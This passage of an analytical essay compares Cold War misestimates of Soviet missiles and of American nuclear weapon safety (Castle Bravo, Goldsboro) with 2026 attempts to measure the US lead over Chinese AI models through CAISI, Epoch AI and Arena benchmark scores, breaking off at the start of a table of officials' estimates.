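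Because the photographs covered so much territory, finding few missiles in them was strong evidence that the Soviets had few. Suppose the Soviets had had 200 launchers, the top of the majority's February 1960 range for mid-1961, in 25 complexes of eight. If each complex had an even chance of lying in the area photographed, analysts should have found 12 or 13, and the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500. Complexes were not placed at random, and cloud or camouflage could have hidden some, but these factors were unlikely to hide a force that large. The U-2 had photographed too little to support the same inference.

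A spy in Moscow, the Soviet military intelligence colonel Oleg Penkovsky, had already told the Americans in the spring of 1961 that the ICBM programme Khrushchev boasted about was practically non-existent. The CIA did not rely on his word alone, but the photographs supported him. The Air Force still dissented, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, nearly three times the number they actually had by then.

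The alarm had been about missiles that could reach the United States, but the satellites did confirm earlier estimates of the Soviet medium-range force. The agencies had believed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Western Europe, and the September estimate kept that figure with more confidence.

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scare may have brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. This seems too long for development, since the United States had made the Atlas missile a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The scare probably had more effect on how many missiles the country bought, but it was not the only cause, because the Kennedy administration settled on about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a newer and cheaper model, after the gap had disappeared.

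### The Soviet build-up

Penkovsky had also warned, again correctly, that the Soviet Union would eventually have a great many missiles, because its leaders could direct the whole economy towards making them. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967. The Soviets passed that number around 1969, and by 1 October 1972 they had an estimated 1,527 launchers, according to a declassified intelligence paper published by The Black Vault.

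Few people in Washington expected this in the mid-1960s. McNamara told *U.S. News & World Report* in April 1965 that the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race and were not trying to catch up. He saw no sign that they wanted a strategic force as large as the American one. An article in *The New Republic*, which put American superiority at "approximately 3 or 4 to 1", remarked that the Russians seemed to have dropped out of the arms race.

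The official forecasts were less sweeping but still too low. In October 1964 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers in 1970, and a year later they raised this to 500 to 800. The actual number was roughly 1,300. The agencies knew the current balance fairly well but were too optimistic about the future American lead.

The satellites could not have revealed the whole build-up in advance. A launch site took about eighteen months to two years to build, so photographs gave good warning that far ahead and little beyond that. An earlier estimate published by the State Department forecast 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964 and 250 to 350 for mid-1965, when the force would still consist almost entirely of second-generation missiles. The Soviets were developing a third generation, including the small SS-11, and from 1966 they put hundreds of SS-11s into underground silos.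 Their earlier cutback of one of the two second-generation types had looked like restraint.

The Soviets also built launchers faster than the agencies had once thought possible. In September 1961 the US intelligence community judged that 100 or possibly even 150 launchers a year would be feasible from about 1963. Between mid-1963 and October 1972, the Soviets went from 91 launchers to 1,527, an average increase of about 155 a year. An analyst who had projected the upper rate forward in 1963 would have come closer than those who tried to judge what Moscow wanted, even though projecting from feasible rates had failed badly before 1961.

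### Wohlstetter's comparison

Wohlstetter, who had warned about the bombers in 1959, returned to the subject in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. By then many people believed that American officials habitually exaggerated Soviet strength. McNamara had helped spread this idea in a 1967 speech, in which he said that the United States had built more missiles than it needed because it could not be sure of Soviet plans, and that each side's precautions provoked the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes this "action-reaction" account and traces its use as an argument against American weapons programmes to the early 1960s.

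Wohlstetter tested the belief by comparing 51 forecasts of Soviet forces, made from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviets eventually deployed. The forecasts came from the Secretary of Defense, who each year gave Congress a range for the number of ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and bombers that the Soviets would have some years later.

| Part of the forecast range | Times the Soviets exceeded it, out of 51 | Share |
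|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 49 | 96% |
| High end | 42 | 82% |

The low end of the forecasts was never too high. If the forecasts had been unbiased, the outcome should have been above the midpoint about half the time. Wohlstetter also argued that "race" was the wrong word, because American spending on strategic weapons had been falling while Soviet forces grew. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term misled as much as it informed. He still thought the popular belief in a race was reasonable, since each country treated the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programmes closely.

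Wohlstetter's critics, among them the political scientist Michael Nacht, replied in the same journal that he had counted launchers and bombers but left out quality, although much of the competition by then concerned accuracy, multiple warheads and missile defences. Some American officials had greatly overestimated Soviet missile defences in the 1960s, and fear of those defences helped justify putting several warheads on each American missile. Critics also argued that the Pentagon planned its forces against a worse threat than it expected, rather than around the published forecasts, so officials could underestimate the Soviet force and still buy too much.

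These objections weaken Wohlstetter's case against the idea of a race more than his finding that the forecasts were too low, which holds regardless of what the Pentagon bought. But the figure of 51 forecasts is misleadingly large, because each year's statement covered several future years, and one unexpected Soviet decision in the middle of the decade could make dozens of overlapping forecasts wrong. His sample also began in 1962, just after the largest overestimates, so it can't show whether American officials were optimistic or alarmist over the whole Cold War.

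### Whether the second error was a reaction to the first

Analysts embarrassed by forecasts that were too high may well aim lower the next time. The politics also shifted toward lower estimates, because the Air Force, which still expected a very large Soviet force, had been the most wrong in 1961. With that record, it would have had trouble persuading anyone in 1964, even with a good argument.

The timing does not fit a simple overreaction to the shock of 1961, because the analysts' next forecast, made that September for mid-1963, was correct rather than too low. In the same estimate, they still judged that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers, and they warned that Moscow might not yet have decided how many to build by 1966. The largest underestimates came a few years later, when the Soviets had paused between generations of missiles. Khrushchev's successors were about to order far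 more, but photographs could not have shown that decision before it was made.

The later underestimates are harder to excuse than the earlier ones. By 1966 and 1967 satellites were photographing new Soviet silos in large numbers, yet the forecasts given to Congress still tended to be too low. Analysts apparently kept expecting the Soviets to stop building soon, perhaps at or below the American total, because the Americans saw no use for more missiles themselves.

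The analysts' methods connected the two errors more clearly. Before 1961 they had based their estimates on what Soviet factories could produce, which was far more than the Soviets chose to build. Corona photographs let them count launch sites instead. This corrected the estimate of the current force, but a five-year forecast had to include sites that the Soviets had not yet started, which the photographs could not show. For those, analysts relied on assumptions about Soviet aims. In 1960 they had assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States, and by 1965 they assumed that it would settle for a smaller force than the American one. Both assumptions proved wrong. Because the two errors arose in much the same way, a change of mood is not needed to explain the second.

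The evidence of a reaction is better for the 1970s. Wohlstetter's articles helped persuade the Ford administration to let a group of outside experts, called Team B, challenge the CIA's estimates in 1976. Team B judged the Soviet threat to be much greater than the CIA did, and many Americans came to fear a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviets had fewer than half that number, and Podvig concludes that the United States had again seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do.

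## Nuclear weapons that behaved differently from what their owners expected

The United States misjudged its own nuclear weapons as well as Soviet ones, although it knew far more about its own. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had predicted, and its fallout reached people the planners had thought safe. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch kept one of its two hydrogen bombs from exploding. Both were control errors, in which the Americans were too confident about how their own weapons would behave.

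### Castle Bravo

The United States carried out the Castle Bravo nuclear test on a reef at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and still the largest yield of any American test.

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic explosion to squeeze and heat a second stage until light atoms fuse. The easiest atoms to fuse are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce, and half of any stock decays in about twelve years, so Bravo made its own from a solid fuel of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium, releasing energy and another neutron. But lithium-6 makes up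 less than 8 per cent of natural lithium, and enriching it is expensive. The rest is lithium-7, which splits only when hit by fast neutrons, such as those from fusion. It then yields helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6.

*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports modern Los Alamos calculations showing that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. A separate check with the Livermore laboratory's codes gave similar results. The paper does not describe the calculations in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but agreement between two weapons laboratories is fairly strong evidence. For decades, popular histories and some of Los Alamos's own documents had blamed the extra yield on lithium-7, which the designers had supposedly treated as nearly inert. Bates and Chadwick call this explanation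 false, though it was plausible because the known rate of the lithium-7 reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. They suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

Safety planners had allowed for a much larger explosion than the designers expected. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a radio message of 18 February 1954 in which Los Alamos gave about 15 megatons as the upper limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had already told planners to keep aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger yield. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a Pentagon agency, so they may have been inclined to defend the planners, but the message predates the test.

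As a judgment of American power, the 6-megaton forecast was pessimistic. The harmful optimism was about fallout.

### Rongelap and the Lucky Dragon

Rongelap Atoll is about 110 miles from Bikini. White ash from the pulverised reef began falling there within hours, and children played in it. Many islanders vomited, and their skin itched and burned. The Americans took two days to evacuate the islanders. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) counts 236 evacuees from the Marshall Islands, plus 28 American servicemen. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the land was still contaminated.

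Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. Later research put the crew's dose at 290 roentgens, more than seventy times the American limit for atomic workers. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver ailments that radiation may have made worse. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

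Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted. The test's weather officers objected, with good reason. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the important high-altitude winds were only about ten degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. At Rongelap's distance, ten degrees comes to about 19 miles.

Bravo's forecasters erred mainly by giving too little weight to fallout from the head of the mushroom cloud, which spread out in the stratosphere. This fallout would have contaminated the atolls even if the yield had been what the designers expected. Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. Bravo was also on a reef, and coarse coral debris falls quickly. The planners had developed a way of testing on barges partly to reduce local fallout, but they kept Bravo on land because its instruments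 needed solid ground.

Some months before the Bravo test, scientists had tried to estimate its fallout by scaling up the pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Bravo turned out to be nearly 14,000 times as powerful as that explosion. Even when they repeated the calculation with the true yield, which enlarged the pattern about 24 times in each direction (the cube root of 14,000), the pattern did not reach the inhabited atolls. The planners knew that Nevada was a poor guide to fallout from a coral reef and gave the estimate little weight. But at a midnight briefing before the test, they discussed Rongelap by name and concluded that no fallout should reach it. According to *The Bravo Accident*, that night they also downgraded the weather outlook to unfavourable and ordered their own ships 50 miles further out.

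The fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* was 14 miles outside the official Danger Area of 57,000 square miles. The Americans had drawn this area to keep foreign observers away, though many accounts treat it as a badly drawn fallout zone. They had even moved its eastern edge so that the people of Rongelap could go on fishing and gathering food at a neighbouring atoll. To protect ships from radiation, they searched a wedge stretching 500 miles downwind before each test. This protection depended on the accuracy of the fallout forecast, and neither radar nor patrol aircraft found the *Lucky Dragon*. After the accident, the Navy created a danger zone ten times as large.

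### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two bombs of about 4 megatons each broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructs the accident from documents by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' safety and arming systems. Each bomb had a pin that the crew could pull from the cockpit with a cord, but the twisting bomb bay pulled the pin out of one of them. That bomb fell clear and its generator came on. Pressure switches closed, a parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries started. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The ready/safe switch, which the crew set from the cockpit, was still on "safe" and blocked the signal.

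The other bomb fell without a parachute, and its high-voltage battery never started. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned this bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts. The same kind of switch had kept the first bomb from detonating.

A Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which ready/safe switches had operated inadvertently. In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia safety expert, concluded that three of the four safety devices on the Goldsboro bomb had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes him as saying the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert, which meant keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. An engineer in the Sandia film notes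 that one could also say the bomb worked exactly as designed. The last switch did, but the designers had not meant to rely on it alone.

Officials had been far more confident beforehand. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. That August, an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". A Sandia study of February 1959 estimated the chance of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million.

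### Safeguards that fail together

Four safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times give the same figure of one in a hundred million, provided they fail independently (0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸). Sandia may have reached its number in another way, but the multiplication shows how easily such numbers arise. Now suppose that a single event, such as an aircraft breaking up, has a chance *c* of defeating every safeguard at once. With *n* safeguards that otherwise fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is

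*c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

| Chance of a shared failure (*c*) | Four safeguards | Five safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand |

Even a one-in-a-million chance of a shared failure makes the total risk about a hundred times greater than it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and adding a fifth safeguard then barely reduces that risk.

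At Goldsboro, the aircraft's break-up defeated three of the four safeguards. The pressure switches and the timer offered little protection in such an accident, because they detected whether the bomb was falling, and the break-up made it fall. In the example, losing three safeguards would raise the risk from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred, the failure rate of the last switch.

Engineers later tried to control the order in which parts would fail. Sandia Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* traces "strong links" and "weak links" to a safety programme that began in 1968. A strong link is a switch that closes only on a signal too distinctive for a crash or fire to produce by chance. A weak link is a part the bomb needs to explode. It fails early in a fire, which disables the bomb before the fire can damage the strong link.

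The safety argument as a whole can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the true probability of a catastrophe *X* as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term alone comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. These inputs are guesses. A flaw could also mean that the report overstated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall.

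### Coded locks

A ready/safe switch does little to stop someone with access to the bomb who decides to use it. The 1959 Sandia study had covered the risk of an "overzealous" officer as well as the risk of accidents. At the end of 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Sandia was developing a lock that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

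The strategic forces took much longer to adopt coded locks because their commanders feared that a jammed lock or missing code would prevent retaliation. The Strategic Air Command's bombers and land-based missiles had no working coded controls until the 1970s, and the Trident missile submarines had none until 1997. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the locks useless. The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014.

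Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, wrote in February 1959 that safety had to be balanced against reliability and "quick reaction time". Safety did not always conflict with these aims. Power wanted to remove the cords that pulled out the bombs' safety pins because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. The Air Force had begun removing the cords by January 1961, but the bombs at Goldsboro still had them, and the cords pulled out the pins.

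### Sagan and the dispute over accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly linked that one fault causes the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards can add to the complexity and hide faults. Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few accidents for such dangerous work, and credited backup equipment and staff, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

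The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against declassified military records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear weapons should have been a favorable case for the Berkeley group's theory, since nobody doubted the stakes and the armed forces could afford plenty of safeguards. Sagan found many more close calls than the public had known about. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a sentry in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

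Another of Sagan's cases was the American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. To guard against false warnings, the Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying over the station so that its crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked if the station went silent. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion there could have silenced the station and the bomber together, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

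La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations achieve unusually good records and had never claimed that any organisation could rule out accidents. They could also count Sagan's close calls in their favour, because a person or a device prevented a disaster each time. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually but gives no date.

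The record does count against the Berkeley group on learning from mistakes. The physicist who wrote the 1959 Sandia study had to collect accident data from armed services that the National Security Archive calls "recalcitrant". Airborne alert flights continued for seven years after Goldsboro and ended only after bombers had also crashed in Spain and Greenland.

### What a clean record can prove

In more than eighty years, no accident with a nuclear weapon is known to have caused a nuclear explosion. This is evidence that the safeguards work, because some of the accidents were severe. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and in several of them a bomb's conventional explosives went off. If each accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of none in all 32 would have been only about 5 per cent,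 so the average risk was probably lower than 9 per cent. But many of the early accidents did not test the safeguards, because the bomb did not contain its nuclear core and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

The record of eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion practically rules out an annual risk as high as 10 per cent, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is tiny. If the annual risk is *r*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰. This is about 1 in 4,600 if *r* is 10 per cent, 45 per cent if *r* is 1 per cent, and almost 100 per cent if *r* is one in a million. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under a one-in-a-million risk as under a 1 per cent risk, which is ten thousand times greater. The risk also varied, and was probably highest between the late 1950s and 1968, when bombers on airborne alert carried weapons with their nuclear cores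 sealed inside. Even a 5 per cent annual risk would have left a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten such years.

After the crashes in Spain and Greenland, American safety officials set a limit of one in a million on the yearly chance of an accidental detonation anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. It would take about three million years without an accidental detonation to show from experience alone, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the arsenal met this limit. Any claim to meet it must therefore rest on engineering analysis. The same is true of AI developers' assurances about their models, which have far shorter records.

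In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not predict how likely some weapons were to explode in certain kinds of accident. This might have justified replacing the entire stockpile, but senior officials decided that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could order more studies and wait for better weapons. The decision disturbed Sandia's experts, who then identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia review of the years up to 1986 still listed all four types as a concern.

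## How the American lead over China in AI is measured

Anyone judging the American lead in AI can try the Chinese models directly, whereas Cold War analysts had to estimate Soviet weapons they could not see. The leading Chinese companies publish most of their models as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Even so, estimates of the lead in 2026 range from about two months to about nine. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests used and in how the lead is defined.

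A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs in computer programs, and a model's result is the percentage it completes correctly. To express China's lag in months, an evaluator combines results from several benchmarks into one score, then counts the months since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

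The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, tests American and foreign AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated V4 Pro, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models released so far. The table compares V4's results on nine benchmarks with those of two American models.

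| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
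| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and well behind it in hacking, rewriting software and abstract puzzles.

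The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI used the simplest version, which has one parameter for each task:

P(success) = σ(capability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e raised to the power of capability − difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

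CAISI converted capability into points resembling Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point advantage means tenfold odds. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points then multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

(In CAISI's chart, 200 points is a threefold increase in odds, which would make the factor 12.5, but the three is probably 3.16 rounded.) With a factor of 14, GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. Where V4 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 per cent of the time, and where V4 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent. The same advantage therefore raises the success rate a lot on hard tasks and very little on easy ones.

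The factor of 14 is hard to find in the table. On the hacking test, GPT-5.5's overall odds were only about five times V4's, and on most of the other tests the ratio was smaller. This is largely because each benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and V4 solves 99 per cent of the easy ones, 50 per cent of the medium ones and 1 per cent of the hard ones. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy ones, 93 per cent of the medium ones and 12 per cent of the hard ones. V4 would score 50 per cent overall and GPT-5.5 69 per cent, which makes GPT-5.5's overall odds only about twice as good.

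The model also assumes that a single number can describe each system's ability. Opus 4.6 finished 199 points above V4, yet V4 beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, so a user who mainly wanted mathematics would have been wrong to consider V4 the weaker system.

### From 460 points to eight months

CAISI plotted the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitted a straight trend line for each country. V4's score in April 2026 was about what the American line had reached eight months earlier. The model with the closest score was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

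If American models gained 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month, then CAISI's margin of error for V4's score, 28 points either way, equals about half a month. The choice of tests affects the estimated lead far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

V4 did worst on three tests. Two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public. CAISI built PortBench and also assembled the third test, which covers hacking. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so the three tests would make up half of the total across the nine benchmarks in the table. In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an anonymous commenter gave the uncharitable reading that American models had done best "on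 benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese government evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion.

CAISI had tried to prevent this kind of suspicion. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that the model was working properly. These are good precautions, but benchmarks chosen in advance can still be unrepresentative, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench.

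DeepSeek's selection deserves less trust than CAISI's, because a developer can see its results before deciding which to publish. It can also train a model to do well on public tests, which is the main reason for keeping some tests private. Epoch AI, a non-governmental research organisation, reports evidence that on private benchmarks, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. V4 was therefore probably more than two months behind. The eight-month figure is less certain, because it depends on how much weight the hacking and puzzle tests deserve.

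### Two kinds of lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

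For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American score was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out. The lag would then grow by a day every day until a better Chinese model appeared, so an estimate made just before a Chinese release shows a longer lag than one made just after.

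These are all backward-looking lags. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that people usually mean the backward-looking one, since the other requires a forecast. If the leader is *G* points ahead, has been improving at a rate *a*, and the follower will improve at a rate *b*, then

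backward-looking lag = *G* / *a*

forward-looking lag = *G* / *b*

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, averaged 8 points below the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Epoch reports that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. Dividing 8 by 14 gives a backward-looking lag of about seven months, the time since the frontier was at the open-weight models' level. The forward-looking lag, the time open-weight models will take to reach the frontier's level in that period, is also about seven months if they improve at the same rate, but nearly ten months at 10 points a year and about five at 20.

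Epoch estimated the average lag for those months at four months, because it used a generous definition of catching up. It refitted the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an American one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The same test results can therefore yield a lag of four, six or seven months.

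The backward-looking lag also does not reflect the leader's latest advance. Suppose an American company releases a model 10 points better than any before it. The backward-looking lag stays the same, because the date when American models passed the best Chinese model's level has not changed. But the gap grows from 8 points to 18. At 14 points a year, the forward-looking lag grows from seven months to about fifteen. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that China's backward-looking lag was about five months, and that China would need roughly nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model.

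Officials who want to know how long the United States will be the only country with some dangerous capability need the forward-looking lag. Forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb estimated the same kind of lag. Forward-looking estimates for AI are subject to the same errors because they depend on what the rival will do next, which even an accurate benchmark cannot show.

### Stanford's 2.7 per cent

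Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) was typical of the press coverage. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

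The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of 1,464. On an Elo-type scale, it predicts that voters will prefer the American model with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

A voter would choose Claude's answer about 56 times in 100, which is a small but real advantage. The percentage lead in ratings means much less, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings matter. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the American lead would become 8.4 per cent, and if it added 1,000, the lead would become 1.6 per cent, but voters would still prefer Claude about 56 per cent of the time. Calculated the same way, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 in CAISI's scores would be 58 per cent.

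The Arena and CAISI results are compatible. Many questions people ask a chatbot are easy for both countries' best models, and Arena voters may not notice a mistake in a long technical answer. The two models can therefore be nearly level in everyday conversation while one is much better at difficult work that a computer can check. Stanford's judgment that the gap had "effectively closed", quoted in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), is fair for everyday conversation but not for that difficult work.

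Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, also expresses the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), its figure fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily reports that it was about 3 per cent by October. Where scores cannot exceed 100, such a gap can narrow because the follower is catching up or because both models already answer nearly every question correctly. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5, but those tests left little room to show a larger difference between the top models.

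### The figures of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The New York Times put the gap at about six months that same month. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a Chinese model had matched an American one within 93 days.

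These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the lead grew from four months to nine and then fell to three. Mozilla's four months described present models, while the nine months were an upper limit on what might happen. The 93 days were the time between two particular models on one index. On another index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same Chinese model was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models. To show that the lead had changed, one would have to use the same method at both dates.

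The choice of index can matter as much as the date. In July, scaling01 calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months on Epoch's. More than half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index was on agent tasks and short programming problems, in which Chinese models are strong.

### What officials and executives have estimated

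Public debate about the lead relies more on what prominent people say than on any index. The record below begins in 2021 and includes statements from both countries. Its sources are a government commission's report, congressional testimony, official and company statements, a conference talk and interviews. In the interviews, Nicolas Chaillan spoke to the Financial Times, Joe Tsai to a podcast of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Liang Wenfeng to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Eric Schmidt to ABC, Kai-Fu Lee to Reuters, Demis Hassabis to CNBC and Zhang Yaqin to China Daily.

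| Date | Speaker | Estimate | Position and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | China could overtake the United States within ten years on current trends | The commission was asking for much more federal spending on AI |
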